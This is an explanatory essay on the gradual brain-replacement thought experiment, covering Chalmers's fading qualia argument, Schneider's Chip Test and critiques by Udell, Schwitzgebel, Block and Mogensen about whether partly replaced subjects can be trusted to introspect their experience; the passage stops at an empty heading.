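# Trusting Introspection Midway Through Brain Replacement When the Fully Replaced Brain Is Doubted

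## What is gradual brain replacement, and why ask about its middle stages?

Gradual brain replacement is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind. Surgeons replace a person's neurons, one at a time, with silicon chips that do the same work, until no neurons remain. The person keeps talking and acting exactly as before. Philosophers use this thought experiment to ask whether consciousness depends on what a brain is made of or only on how its parts work together. A subject is conscious, or has experience, when there is something it is like to be that subject, for example when tasting coffee or having a headache. Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience, such as the taste and the ache, "qualia".

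Gradual brain replacement starts with an ordinary human being, whom nearly everyone takes to be conscious, and ends with a silicon brain, about which people disagree. The best-known argument that the silicon brain is conscious uses the stages in between, and it depends on partly replaced people being roughly right about their own experience. Someone who doubts what the silicon brain says about itself may not be entitled to assume they are right.

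### The procedure

The standard description comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, whose *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) defends a principle of organizational invariance. Under this principle, any system with the same fine-grained functional organization as a conscious system has exactly the same kind of experiences. A functional organization, in his sense, is a pattern of causal relations. To specify one, you list the components and their possible states, and state how each component's next state and the system's output depend on earlier states and inputs. It doesn't matter what the components are made of. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share such a pattern in enough detail to determine all their behaviour, and are in corresponding states at the time. Without the second condition, a sleeping twin would count as an isomorph of a waking one. Chalmers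 thinks the level of single neurons is probably detailed enough for brains.

The surgery builds an isomorph in small steps. First, a chip replaces one neuron. Tiny transducers convert the electrical signals and chemical ions that would have reached the neuron into a digital signal. The chip computes how the neuron would have responded, and effectors convert the result into electrical and chemical outputs. The surrounding neurons receive the same inputs the original neuron would have sent, so they and everything downstream of them keep firing as they would have.

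Next, the surgeons replace a neighbouring neuron. They can then connect the two adjacent chips with an ordinary digital link instead of a clumsy chemical interface. Groups of chips grow across the brain, with chemical interfaces remaining only at their edges, until chips have replaced every neuron. If glial cells (the brain's supporting cells) turn out to matter, the surgeons replace those too. The body stays connected throughout, and its movements never change.

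Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, number the stages of replacement from r0, the original person, to rn, the fully replaced brain, and use ri for any intermediate stage. A late stage is one at which most of the brain is silicon. Chalmers calls the last member of the same series "Robot", and Schwitzgebel elsewhere numbers the members Entity 0 to Entity N. Chalmers credits Pylyshyn, Savitt and Cuda, who discussed such cases before him, in the first half of the 1980s.

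Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, a book manuscript forthcoming with Cambridge University Press, sides with the philosopher Rosa Cao, who doubts that anyone could do this even in principle. A neuron's membrane holds tens of thousands of ion channels with differing sensitivities. Signal timing depends on the lengths of the neuron's branches, and nitric oxide passes through the membrane and acts on structures inside. A device that matched all this might have to be another biological neuron. Chalmers replies that his principle concerns only functional isomorphs, so it doesn't apply to silicon if no silicon isomorph can exist. That seems right, but it means he has shown only that a silicon isomorph would be conscious if there could be one. The dispute about introspection is over what follows if there could.

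### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers argues by reductio, which means assuming the opposite of his conclusion and showing that it leads somewhere hard to believe.

1. Suppose that rn, although a functional isomorph of r0, has no experience at all.
2. Since r0 has rich experience, experience must either have vanished suddenly at some step or faded over many steps.
3. Sudden loss would mean that exchanging a single neuron wiped out a whole field of experience. That would take a brute discontinuity in the laws of nature.
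4. Fading would mean that some intermediate stage has experience that is faint but not yet gone. Chalmers calls this person Joe.
5. Joe is a functional isomorph of r0, so he says and judges whatever r0 would have said and judged. He calls his experience vivid when it is faint.
6. It is very implausible that a conscious, rational being with nothing wrong with its thinking could be so mistaken about its own experience.
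7. So experience probably neither vanishes nor fades, and rn is probably conscious after all.

The third step has met the least resistance. If one neuron made all the difference, surgeons could switch someone's visual experience on and off by swapping that neuron in and out. Any particular threshold, such as half the brain or a quarter, would look arbitrary, and one could shrink the steps until exchanging a few molecules ended experience. Chalmers anticipates the reply that small causes sometimes have large effects, as in chaotic systems. He points out that the dependence in those systems is still continuous, so intermediate causes have intermediate effects, which would again mean that experience fades. Even Schwitzgebel, who criticizes the argument, is inclined to agree that consciousness would not disappear at a single neuron.

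The argument therefore depends on Joe. Chalmers puts him at a basketball game, among shouting fans and the smell of junk food, with a throbbing headache. Where r0 sees the players' uniforms as bright red and yellow, Joe perhaps sees tepid pink and murky brown. He hears the crowd as a distant rumble and feels the headache as the mildest twinge. Shades of red that look different to r0 look the same to Joe, because if every distinction lasted until the final moment and then vanished, the loss would again be sudden. Yet Joe exclaims over the brilliant uniforms and may even complain about the noise, which is why Chalmers calls him "utterly out of touch with his conscious experience".

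Seeing pale pink is arguably having a different experience rather than less of one, but this does little harm to the argument, because pink can stand in for whatever fading would be like as long as Joe's description of his experience is badly wrong. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, raises the same objection but drops it because he thinks half-present consciousness may be impossible to imagine anyway.

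Chalmers calls the case a plausibility argument, not a proof. He allows that fading is *logically* possible, since there seems to be no contradiction in a being as deluded as Joe. His argument is about natural possibility, meaning what could happen under the laws of the actual world. An opponent can still accept that someone like Joe could exist, or that consciousness could vanish suddenly, but the thought experiment is meant to show that both views are implausible.

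Chalmers's argument also differs from the old puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into a non-heap, so a single grain ends up counting as a heap. That puzzle depends on ignoring the vague cases in the middle. Chalmers accepts that there could be a continuum between full experience and none, and objects to the middle cases because of the mistakes that people like Joe would have to make.

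Some critics use that continuum to challenge the argument. Mogensen, in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, starts from the assumptions that consciousness has vague boundaries and that conscious neural activity has a particular kind of holistic structure. Others challenge the sixth step, the claim that someone in Joe's position would not be so badly wrong. This step involves introspection.

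### What it means to trust a middle stage

In Chalmers's scenario, the chips preserve every cause of speech, so the patient reports vivid experience at every stage from r0 to rn, whether or not her experience is vivid. She never says that colours are getting dimmer, so the question of whether to believe such a report doesn't arise.

A patient might notice the fading but be unable to say so. John Searle imagined a case like this, in which a patient wants to cry out that he is going blind but hears his own voice calmly describe a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient's brain has no way to form the extra thought. Unless one accepts a very strong form of dualism, beliefs, desires and amazement must show up somewhere in a system's workings. The workings at each stage match those of a person who is merely enjoying the game, and the surviving neurons do what they always did. If Chalmers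 is right, the patient would neither notice nor report the fading.

So trusting introspection at ri means believing that ri would notice if consciousness were fading, rather than accepting a report that it is. Schwitzgebel (2022), in an earlier post also called *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, restates the reasoning simply: if consciousness disappeared during replacement, you would notice; you would not notice; therefore it would not disappear. The second premise follows from how the replacement is engineered, so only the first depends on trusting introspection.

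Because the chips settle in advance what ri will say, nobody learns anything by listening. Chalmers makes this point about his companion argument, Dancing Qualia, in which a switch flips a person back and forth between a neural circuit and a silicon duplicate. The subject will report no change, so "there is no point performing the experiment: we know what the result will be". A fuel gauge that read "full" whatever was in the tank would be useless, and a report fixed in advance seems, at first sight, no better. The report could still be informative if what a person judges were linked to what the person experiences, strongly enough that the report could not stay the same while the experience faded. Chalmers's sixth step asserts such a link. In his 2026 manuscript, Schwitzgebel agrees with Chalmers about what ri will say and why, but concludes that self-report is just what one should expect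 to fail here.

### Schneider's Chip Test

The philosopher Susan Schneider treated the thought experiment as a procedure that people might one day undergo. People may want to move their minds into more durable hardware, and she worried that if silicon cannot support consciousness, they would end their conscious lives without their friends noticing.

Susan Schneider's 2019 book *Artificial You*, as Udell and Schwitzgebel report it, gives two reasons to take seriously the possibility that an artificial brain would have no experience. The chemical differences between carbon and silicon matter a great deal to life, so they might matter to consciousness too. Human brains also do much sophisticated processing without experience, such as extracting a three-dimensional scene from the light that reaches the eye, and an artificial brain might do all of its processing that way. Philosophers use the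 word "zombie" for a being that is outwardly normal but has no experience.

Schneider (2016), in a reply that Schwitzgebel posted on his blog, imagines that in 2045 you go to a company called I,Brain for an upgrade. You stay awake while surgeons replace a part of your brain responsible for some aspect of consciousness with a microchip. If you lose something, such as part of your visual field, she writes that "you will probably notice", and the loss is a sign that the chip is the wrong stuff. If you notice no loss, the surgeons move on to the next part. The chips pass the whole test if they replace your entire brain without you ever detecting a loss.

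Each replaced piece must be smaller than whatever any theory in play regards as the physical basis of consciousness, so that losses would come bit by bit and the patient would have a chance to notice them. A pass is supposed to be good evidence that the chips support consciousness. One failure proves little, since the engineers may have wired the chip badly, and Schneider would blame the material only after years of failed attempts. She also sets aside "sham" chips, which are deliberately designed to fool the rest of the brain. She thinks they would be expensive to make and hard to keep secret. Schwitzgebel, commenting on her reply, was not sure that a sham chip would be harder to build than a genuine one.

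Unlike Chalmers's scenario, Schneider's Chip Test does not assume that the chips are perfect functional isomorphs of the tissue they replace, and she does not expect real chips to be. A patient might report a loss, so the absence of a report carries some information, but that information may be only about function. The patient would complain if a faulty chip disturbed the rest of the brain, but not if the chip sent out all the right signals, whether or not experience remained. The better the engineering, the closer the test comes to Chalmers's case, in which the patient is certain not to report a loss. Udell and Schwitzgebel allow the test a modest use in checking function. A theorist who thinks that consciousness depends on a certain intermediate level of organization could use the swaps to check whether the chips preserve it.

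### The audience objection

Udell and Schwitzgebel's objection, published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2021, concerns whom the Chip Test is meant to persuade. Optimists about silicon already believe that rn is conscious, so they need no test. The test is for skeptics, who doubt that rn is conscious without being certain that it isn't, and who therefore don't trust rn when it says "I've just checked, and I'm as conscious as ever". Yet the test works only if these skeptics believe ri, who says the same thing and has many of the same chips. That would be reasonable only if ri were a better witness to its own experience than rn is. Udell and Schwitzgebel ask for "some principled reason" to think so, and find that Schneider has not given one. They call this an audience problem, because the skeptics who need the test should not accept its result.

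In his 2022 post, Schwitzgebel applied the objection to Chalmers's argument, which is also meant for people who are unsure whether rn, the fully replaced brain, is conscious. He had already argued against Dancing Qualia in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* (2010), saying that introspection could miss a real change in experience if the signals reaching it stayed the same. The 2024 version mentions that Ned Block had published a similar critique in a book the year before.

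His most recent statements are much shorter and have a different emphasis. In the articles and posts up to 2024, he mostly compares ri with rn and demands a reason to treat them differently. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?*, omits the comparison and argues directly for distrust, on the grounds that the chips would perfectly mimic whatever inputs introspection relies on, "leaving you none the wiser". The 2026 manuscript does much the same. This argument is bolder because it claims that introspection should fail at ri, and that claim itself needs support, whereas asking why anyone should trust ri puts the burden on the defender. The earlier versions contain both arguments, and it helps to distinguish them because a reply to one may not answer the other.

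Schwitzgebel objects that the fading argument gives a doubter no reason to accept that silicon brains have experience. He says in 2024 that he does not mean to reject Chalmers's conclusion that they do, and he has his own argument for a similar one. It rests on how lucky humans would have to be if, of all the sophisticated species that probably exist in the universe, only those with our sort of tissue were conscious.

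Udell and Schwitzgebel argue that both main kinds of theory of introspection leave doubt about whether to trust ri, even the kind that says introspection cannot be wrong. On this infallibilist view, a process counts as introspection only if it gets a real experience right. Some philosophers hold this because they think a proper introspective judgment contains the experience it is about, as in "I'm experiencing *this*", where "this" is the experience itself. On the fallibilist view, introspection gathers information about a separate mental state and, like other ways of gathering information, can err.

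| The skeptic's view of introspection | What the skeptic can think about rn | The doubt that carries over to ri |
|---|---|---|
| Infallibilist | If rn has no experience, it does not introspect; its reports come from some other process | Perhaps ri does not introspect either |
| Fallibilist | Perhaps rn introspects and gets the answer wrong | Perhaps ri introspects unreliably |

The original table also has a column for optimists, where the entry in both rows is that they already believe rn is conscious. The fallibilist also has the option of holding that rn only seems to introspect, in which case she faces the infallibilist's doubt instead of her own.

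The two rows reflect two separate questions about any stage. Genuineness is whether the stage introspects at all, and accuracy is whether what it concludes about its experience is true. To avoid prejudging the first question, we can use *seeming introspection* for a process that yields reports like introspective ones, whether or not it is introspection. Every stage in the series has seeming introspection. Infallibilism guarantees that genuine introspection is accurate, but only by making genuineness harder to establish, since one must show that the stage is right before calling what it does introspection.

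The wording of the infallibilist view differs slightly between the versions. In 2020 Udell and Schwitzgebel describe it as the view that a process must take a conscious experience as its *target* to be genuinely introspective. In 2022 Schwitzgebel says that the process must *accurately represent* its target. Joe's experience is faint, so if he calls it vivid, he might still be genuinely introspecting under the 2020 wording but could not be under the 2022 wording. The later wording fits the word "infallibilist" better, but the earlier one separates making a judgment about a real experience from describing that experience correctly.

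### What a principled ground would have to do

Chalmers offers a candidate for a principled reason to trust ri but not rn. Joe, unlike a nonconscious rn, is conscious and rational, and Chalmers thinks such beings are not so badly mistaken. Others may have better candidates. To judge them, we need to know what makes a reason principled, which Udell and Schwitzgebel do not spell out. A workable definition is a reason to trust ri that does not apply equally to rn and that the skeptic can accept. The four tests below explain this definition in more detail. They are this report's addition and should not be attributed to Chalmers or his critics.

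1. The ground separates ri from rn.
2. It does not presuppose that silicon supports consciousness.
3. It holds at the stages where consciousness would be fading.
4. It secures accuracy as well as genuineness.

The first test rules out the most natural argument for trusting ri's introspection, which is that human introspection is generally reliable and nothing in ri is malfunctioning. Nothing in rn is malfunctioning either, so if that were enough, the skeptic should have trusted rn from the beginning and the series would have been unnecessary. As Schwitzgebel points out, Chalmers needs more than the normal human case and the absence of functional differences.

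Someone could meet the first test by failing the second. Suppose a defender says that ri's cheerful report is true because experience goes with functional organization, so ri has kept the full experience of r0. This may well be true, but the argument was supposed to establish it, and a skeptic who granted it would have no doubts left about rn. The ground has to be one that someone can accept while unsure whether a chip contributes anything to experience. It doesn't have to be acceptable to people who are certain that chips contribute nothing, since the skeptic isn't certain of that.

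The third test is whether a ground for trusting introspection covers the fade-out stages, meaning the stages at which consciousness would be fading if rn has none. Almost anyone will trust r1, who has one chip among some hundred billion neurons, but almost no one thinks that consciousness would be fading at r1. Nobody knows where the fade-out stages fall, and they may not be late. Schwitzgebel suggests that fading would be over well before the last neuron is replaced, so the relevant cases lie somewhere nearer the middle. Udell and Schwitzgebel see no good reason to assume that fading would happen early, when the patient is still mostly biological. How much ri's likeness to rn counts against ri will depend partly on where the fade-out stages fall. A ground that covers only part of the series is worth having only if the fade-out stages lie in that part, and its defender needs some reason to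 think that they do.

A clever argument is most likely to miss the last test. Suppose a defender shows that Joe really does introspect, meaning that he is conscious, he attends to his own experience, and his judgment is only about that experience. This would remove the skeptic's doubt about whether his introspection is genuine. But Chalmers also needs it to be true that Joe would notice if his colour experience had faded, and a person can attend to a faint pink and sincerely call it bright red. If that can happen, fading remains possible, and rn may still have no experience at all.

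## Can a conscious, rational being be wrong about all its experience?

Udell and Schwitzgebel asked for a principled reason to trust ri but not rn, and Chalmers offers one. He concedes that a system with no experience at all might be hopelessly misguided about its experience, because "in a sense there is nobody in there to be wrong". But Joe, the partly replaced man at the basketball game, is conscious, and nothing in his thinking has broken down.

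### Why an empty brain is different

Having no experience differs from misjudging the experience one has. Mogensen mentions a hypothesis that ordinary people's experience comes in discrete frames, like a film, with gaps between them. If so, we should expect nobody to notice the gaps, since no one is present during a gap to notice anything. An rn without experience would be like a gap that never ended, except that the body would go on talking. Joe, by contrast, is having an experience and is wrong about it.

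This does separate ri from rn. The skeptic distrusts rn because rn may have no experience, but that gives her no reason to distrust someone who does have experience. She also doesn't have to find out which of the partly replaced people are conscious, because if consciousness fades, someone in the series must be conscious, rational and badly wrong about himself, and Chalmers claims that no such being exists. If the claim is true, it secures accuracy as well as genuineness, because it limits how wrong a conscious, rational being can be about himself.

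The separation depends on what Chalmers concedes about rn, and not everyone who uses the argument concedes it. *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (Block 2023) quotes the philosopher Michael Tye, who finds it hard to accept that even rn could be radically mistaken about its own experience while being fully rational. If Tye is right, rn's own word is good evidence and the argument doesn't need the intermediate people. But Chalmers's version gives the skeptic a reason to treat ri differently from rn, and Tye's doesn't, because she already doubted rn's word when she came to the argument.

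Whatever experience Joe has does nothing to correct his judgments, because they come from the same causal process as rn's, step for step. Chalmers doesn't claim otherwise. He thinks the laws of nature don't allow a healthy mind's judgments to be so wrong about its experience, and that if they did, consciousness would be much less orderly than we have reason to believe. His argument is therefore only as strong as the evidence for that orderliness.

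### Two principles that fit the same evidence

Chalmers offers as evidence the generalization that, in every familiar case, conscious beings can form accurate judgments about their experience if they have the concepts they need and aren't distracted or irrational. He also looks at familiar cases in which experience fades. Someone dropping off to sleep loses experience little by little, but she doesn't believe that she is wide awake and having intense experiences. A dog's experience of colour is poorer than ours, and so is its ability to tell colours apart. In these cases functioning declines along with experience, and we find none in which experience fades while functioning stays the same, as it would in Joe.

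All these cases involve biological brains, though. A blogger at Vacchablogga explains why this matters by comparing two principles, which we can call broad and narrow:

- **Broad:** No rational being without a functional pathology (a fault in how it works) is systematically out of touch with its own experience.
- **Narrow:** The same holds, but only for beings that consist, and always have consisted, of the sort of material that humans consist of.

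Chalmers needs the broad principle because Joe is partly silicon. But every accurate judgment humans have made about a headache or a colour fits both principles equally. Someone who thinks biology matters to experience will expect humans to judge their experience reliably as they are, but less reliably if their biological material is replaced.

Block makes much the same point with a theory he doesn't take very seriously. Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose have proposed that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny structures that help cells keep their shape. If they are right, then in every familiar case microtubule activity has caused what people say about their experience, and people have been accurate. Joe has lost many of his microtubules, and something else now causes much of what he says. The record of accurate humans doesn't count against Hameroff and Penrose,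 because their theory would lead us to expect it. Block's own view is vaguer. He thinks experience depends on something in our biology, perhaps its electrochemical character, but he can say the same about the record.

The broad principle also covers much more than silicon. Chalmers runs the same argument with homunculi in place of the chips, then has them take over one another's tasks until only one is left, keeping the state of every neuron in written records. If the broad principle holds, the system of marks on paper has experiences too, although the homunculus working on it needn't share them. That may be true, but it goes far beyond what we have observed in people and dogs.

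### Why an experiment would not settle it

Replacing someone's neurons with chips would not decide between the principles, because the chips fix the patient's reports in advance, and an observer would hear the same words whichever principle is true. Any experiment that changes a brain's material while keeping its functions fixed will also leave the reports fixed, so comparing reports cannot show whether the material matters.

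The blogger allows one possible exception. The patient might have evidence during the surgery, since she has the experiences. But nobody else could share that evidence, and she couldn't keep it, because at the end she would make the same judgments whatever she had experienced.

Both principles fit the evidence, but the broad one is simpler because it has no clause about material, and this counts in its favour. The blogger observes, however, that simplicity equally favours the theory that experience depends only on functional organization over theories that add a requirement about material. Anyone who relies on simplicity can argue for that theory directly, without the surgery. The argument from gradual replacement was meant to persuade people whom such general considerations had left undecided, and it doesn't do so if its central premise rests on the same considerations.

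Chalmers would add that the clause about material is arbitrary as well as extra. The molecules in a living brain change all the time while its functions stay the same, and he sees no principled reason why exchanging neurons for silicon should affect experience if this turnover doesn't. Block thinks there could be a reason, because brains don't work like a computer's electrical circuits. In the worm *C. elegans*, for example, two neurons that run the length of the body fire when something touches the worm harshly, and the worm escapes. The same neurons also help the worm sense the position of its body by releasing a chemical from their branches without firing.

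Block's example shows that neurons do some of their work chemically, but not that experience depends on the chemistry. A defender of silicon can say that a good enough chip would reproduce whatever the chemistry does. Block answers that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but this assumes that experience is more like wetness than like calculation. Still, the example makes the narrow principle look less contrived. The skeptic isn't certain that biology matters, but as long as that is a serious possibility, she has no reason to extend the record of biological brains to Joe.

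The broad principle doesn't seem to follow from anything more general about rational beings. If someone put your brain in a vat last night and fed it the usual signals, you would now be wrong about nearly everything around you, with no fault in your reasoning. So rationality doesn't guarantee true beliefs about the world, since the world can change while your reasoning stays the same. As the blogger remarks, experience would be an exception if functional organization fixed it completely, because then it couldn't change while the organization stayed the same, but this is what Chalmers is trying to prove. The infallibilist idea that a judgment can contain the experience it is about would also make experience an exception, but it would need a separate defence.

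### Blindness denial

The discussion so far has assumed that ordinary humans satisfy both principles, but some neurological patients seem not to. Anton's syndrome is a rare condition in which people who have lost their sight deny that they are blind. It results from damage to the visual areas on both sides of the back of the brain, often from a stroke, and the eyes may be healthy. Patients describe rooms and faces they can't see. When they walk into furniture or misidentify an object, they may blame the light or say they need their glasses.

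If these patients have no visual experience, they are conscious people who are wrong about an entire sense. Some might instead be hallucinating, in which case they would be right that they were having visual experiences and wrong only about what was in front of them. Chalmers accepts that they probably have no visual experience, but replies that they are not fully rational. Once the mechanisms that form beliefs are impaired, he says, "anything goes", and a patient might equally believe that he is Napoleon. Joe, by contrast, doesn't confabulate, his beliefs support one another as well as yours or mine, and he seems perfectly sensible in conversation. So Chalmers denies only that a *rational* being with *unimpaired* belief-forming mechanisms could be massively mistaken.

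This reply has some merit. We can tell that something is wrong with a patient who has Anton's syndrome without first deciding what she experiences, because she can't find the door and still doesn't conclude that she is blind. Joe, however, would pass every eye test. He can still distinguish subtly different wavelengths of light, and he never has to make excuses for failing to see something.

But suppose that a patient is as sensible as anyone about money, family and politics, and goes wrong only about her sight. What we call her impairment would then be a fault in one area of belief. If faults that narrow count as impairments, a fault confined to Joe's beliefs about his own experience might count too. He would show none of the usual signs, but that is because the chips preserve his outward behavior. Mogensen considers a version of the surgery in which the surgeons first replace all the neurons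 that encode visual information. If that ended the patient's visual experience and changed nothing else, she would be blind in the relevant sense but would insist that she could see. Mogensen thinks Chalmers needs to explain why this is so much harder to accept than Anton's syndrome, which actually happens.

### Is replacement itself an impairment?

Block questions what "functional pathology" means. Normally, when a person considers her experience of pink, it leads her to judge that she is seeing something pink. When Joe has a pink experience, he judges that he is seeing bright red, and he would deny seeing pink if asked. His introspection doesn't work, and Block asks why that isn't a pathology.

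Chalmers would answer that Joe's processes are working as well as r0's, since Joe is r0's functional isomorph. Block agrees that Joe is healthy in this purely causal sense, which ignores what experiences are like. But he sees no neutral reason to prefer that sense to one that includes the normal link between an experience and the judgment about it. The only reason he can find is the theory that functional organization determines what experiences are like, and Chalmers cannot assume that theory here. Replacing the phrase with a list of conditions that make introspection unreliable, such as distraction and self-deception, doesn't help either, because someone has to decide whether the list includes having chips for neurons. Block thinks that leaving it out begs the question again.

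Block is right that the word "pathology" cannot settle the matter. If we count any failure of introspection as a pathology, then Joe has one, and the broad principle becomes the empty claim that introspection is accurate unless it fails. Chalmers therefore has to use the causal sense, but that doesn't mean he has assumed his conclusion. He could argue by induction, without any theory of consciousness, that people who are healthy in the causal sense are accurate about their experience, as far as anyone has observed, and extend this pattern to Joe. The weakness of this argument, as already described, is that everyone observed has a biological brain, so the evidence doesn't extend to Joe. That objection is enough, though it is weaker than Block's charge of begging the question, which is too strong. Mogensen finds Block's objection understandable but wouldn't be surprised if someone repaired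 the argument, because he thinks something bizarre is obviously going on in Joe.

Block also looks for actual cases in which people's judgments don't match their experience. The one he finds most interesting is anosognosia for hemiplegia, in which patients don't recognize that one side of their body is paralysed. When asked to raise the paralysed arm, they fail but claim to be moving it. Researchers who studied the condition have argued that these patients probably aren't hallucinating the movement. So a patient may be experiencing the arm as still while saying that it is moving.

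This is at best suggestive evidence about introspection. The patients make claims about their arms, and someone can be wrong about her arm without being wrong about her experience of it. Block admits that in the quite a few videos he has watched of such patients, nobody asks the patient whether she is having the *experience* of moving her arm. The patients also behave irrationally, since they fall over when they try to walk on a leg they don't know is paralysed, so Chalmers could class them with the patients who deny their blindness.

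Block's better point is that reasoning, evaluating and deciding rely on different mechanisms from those that get information about an experience into a judgment. The latter could fail while the reasoning went on as well as ever. If perception and cognition are as different as Block argues throughout his book, good reasoning does not rule out such a failure. Joe would then be a rational man with bad information about himself.

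Chalmers and Block both compare the case with the skeptical hypothesis that the world began moments ago, but they draw opposite lessons from it. Chalmers says that we should take unnoticed changes in experience no more seriously than the possibility that the world began five minutes ago. Block imagines texting himself that he has just run out of milk. The text would be misleading if the world had come into existence a fraction of a second ago with false traces of a past. Block argues that such wholesale error is possible, even though nothing in our experience is a precedent for it. This doesn't refute Chalmers, who claimed only that Joe's error was implausible. But Chalmers's comparison isn't apt either, because nobody has any particular reason to suspect that the world is five minutes old, whereas surgeons have removed half of Joe's brain, the only kind of organ we know to produce experience,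 and a person could reasonably suspect that this affects his experience.

### Disputes over how rich experience is

In his 2010 post, Schwitzgebel challenged the principle using the example of healthy people. When asked how much they are experiencing at a given moment, some people say they experience a wide, detailed visual field along with sounds, touches and everything else. Others say they experience only one or a few things at a time. On this sparse view, you don't feel your feet in your shoes unless you think about them. Schwitzgebel doesn't believe that the two sides are just using words differently, or that their experiences differ so much, so at least one side must be radically wrong about its own experience.

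A child who opens the refrigerator to see whether the light is on will always find it on, because opening the door turns it on. Similarly, wondering whether you can feel your feet may produce the feeling, and you may wrongly conclude that it was there all along. Schwitzgebel argued that if ordinary people can be so wrong about how rich their experience is, it isn't absurd for a partly replaced person to be wrong too. This argument goes further than the objection about material, because the ordinary people it relies on are entirely biological. If he is right, even the narrow principle needs qualifying.

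A defender of introspection can reply that some questions about experience are much harder than others. It is easy to tell whether you have a throbbing headache, but hard to tell how much you experience outside your attention, so it is no surprise that people disagree about the latter. If the sparse view is true and you have always held the rich one, then most of what you take yourself to be experiencing right now is missing, which resembles Joe's case. But you are still right about whatever you are attending to, whereas Joe gets the colours of the players' uniforms wrong while looking straight at them, and takes the mildest twinge for a throbbing headache.

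This limits what Schwitzgebel's example can show, but the example still supports part of his case. If healthy people can be wrong about everything outside the focus of attention, Joe could lose much of his experience there without becoming a worse introspector than many philosophers. Chalmers's reason would apply to the experience that remained within the focus of attention.

Another difference is that someone with the wrong view of richness can hope to discover her mistake, and Joe can't. She can be more careful, learn about the refrigerator light, or think of a better way to check. The dispute has been hard to settle, but nothing guarantees that she will stay wrong. Joe, as Chalmers puts it, "is incapable of getting in touch" with his experience. With the chips in place, he can't make any correction that r0 wouldn't have made. His error does seem stranger than hers, because no amount of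 care could remove it.

Schwitzgebel answered that the engineers have set up the case so that the usual ways of detecting a mistake fail. A brain in a vat can't correct its beliefs about its surroundings either, and we don't conclude that such a brain is impossible or that the vat must contain a real landscape. The setup seems to explain why Joe can't correct his mistake without making the mistake mysterious, but not how he comes to be wrong about easy questions in the first place. For that, Schwitzgebel needs the further claim that judgments about experience depend on signals that the chips could imitate.

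Mogensen takes some theories of vision to suggest that introspection can also fail to match experience in a normal brain. On the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's theory, activity confined to areas at the back of the brain can be enough for visual experience, whether or not the person can report it. Block is sympathetic to this view and cites an experiment by Stanislas Dehaene's group. For up to about 180 milliseconds, activity in visual areas was nearly the same whether or not people reported seeing the word they were shown. Block suggests that people may have consciously seen the words they didn't report.

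If so, that counts against Chalmers's picture of an orderly relation between experience and judgment. But these people would be failing to notice an experience they have, whereas Joe claims to have vivid experiences that he lacks. A system for reporting experience might easily leave some out without ever inventing any. Lamme's theory therefore supports the possibility of Joe's kind of error only indirectly, by making it less likely that experience and judgment are inseparable.

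### When little experience remains

Chalmers places Joe about halfway along the series, after his consciousness has degraded considerably but before it has gone. When fading has only just begun, the patient has plenty of experience and is only slightly wrong about it, which is not strange. Near the end she is wrong about nearly everything, but there is hardly a conscious subject left to be wrong. Chalmers already grants that a being with no experience can be completely wrong, so it would be odd if the last trace of a headache made almost the same error nearly impossible. The case against such error should therefore be strongest around the middle of the fading and weaken as experience runs out.

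This alone does not defeat the reductio, which requires only one person who has substantial experience and is substantially wrong about it. If consciousness fades smoothly, there will be such a person wherever in the series the fading occurs. But if it occurs late, when between 80 and 95 percent of the neurons have been replaced, the person halfway through the fading is mostly silicon, and we can infer even less about her from the familiar cases than about someone who has had only a few neurons replaced.

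The broad principle is even less useful for judging a particular patient's report, as in Schneider's test. If a patient with a tenth of her neurons left says that nothing has changed, the principle supports her report only if she is conscious. An observer who is unsure whether silicon can support consciousness doesn't know whether she is. Chalmers could avoid this problem by reasoning about the series as a whole. The observer can do the same, but would then no longer be relying on the patient's report.

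Mogensen doubts that anyone in the series has faint experience. He compares the surgery to gradually replacing the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, without changing its shape. At some point it becomes unclear whether there is still a bronze on the pedestal, but there is never a fainter Aristotle or a bronze of somebody else. If an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, replacing neurons might work the same way. At first the patient definitely has r0's vivid experience. Later it is indeterminate whether she has that experience, and she definitely has no other, until eventually she has none. No one at any stage is definitely conscious and badly wrong about her experience, so Chalmers's principle could be true without ruling anything out. Familiar cases also don't show how a person on the borderline of consciousness would judge herself, since nobody can point to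 an uncontroversial example of such a person.

Chalmers doesn't believe that consciousness has borderline cases. Mogensen replies that a sharp boundary is hard to believe in because humans evolved from single cells by small steps, and that anyone who identifies experience with brain activity should expect vagueness, since it is vague what counts as a brain. His position is easier to challenge when the surgery begins with the visual neurons, because he then has to deny that the patient could lose her visual experience and keep the rest. To deny this, he needs the assumption that the parts of an experience are conscious only as parts of the whole. If that assumption is false, she could be fully conscious of the noise and the headache while being wrong about everything she claimed to see, and Chalmers's principle would apply to her.

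## Does a judgment that contains the experience guarantee genuine introspection?

The argument for trusting Joe has so far rested on how accurate people are in familiar cases, and a skeptic can refuse to extend that record to someone with chips in his brain. Some philosophers think certain judgments about experience are accurate for a different reason, which is that the experience is part of the judgment. If so, the judgment cannot be wrong about the experience, and it shouldn't matter how much of the brain is silicon.

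### How a judgment can contain an experience

In *Renewed Acquaintance* (2012), the philosopher Brie Gertler asks readers to pinch themselves gently and attend to the sensation. Most philosophers agree that you can learn something about your experience this way, but they disagree about how. On one account, attending to a sensation works like looking at an object. The sensation causes a separate judgment about it, and this process can go wrong, as when you misread a clock. On a containment view, the judgment contains the sensation itself, as the "this" in your thought "I'm experiencing *this*". This is like labelling a tin of paint with a dab of the paint, which always shows the right colour, instead of writing a colour name, which could be wrong.

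Udell and Schwitzgebel list Gertler, David Papineau, Chalmers and Uriah Kriegel as defenders of such views, in works from 2001 to 2009. Gertler (2001), in *Introspecting Phenomenal States*, argues that attention alone lets you refer to an experience, without the causal link you need to point out something you see. In her account, attention picks out the experience because the experience is embedded in the thought. Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, holds instead that attention comes first and brings the experience into the thought. Kriegel holds that subjects are aware of every conscious state they have, though Gertler (2012), in *Conscious states as objects of awareness*, thinks his case for this leaves room for a less radical view. If Kriegel is right, Joe is aware of his faint pink simply because he has it, but he might be aware of it without judging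 anything about it.

### Direct judgments and the others

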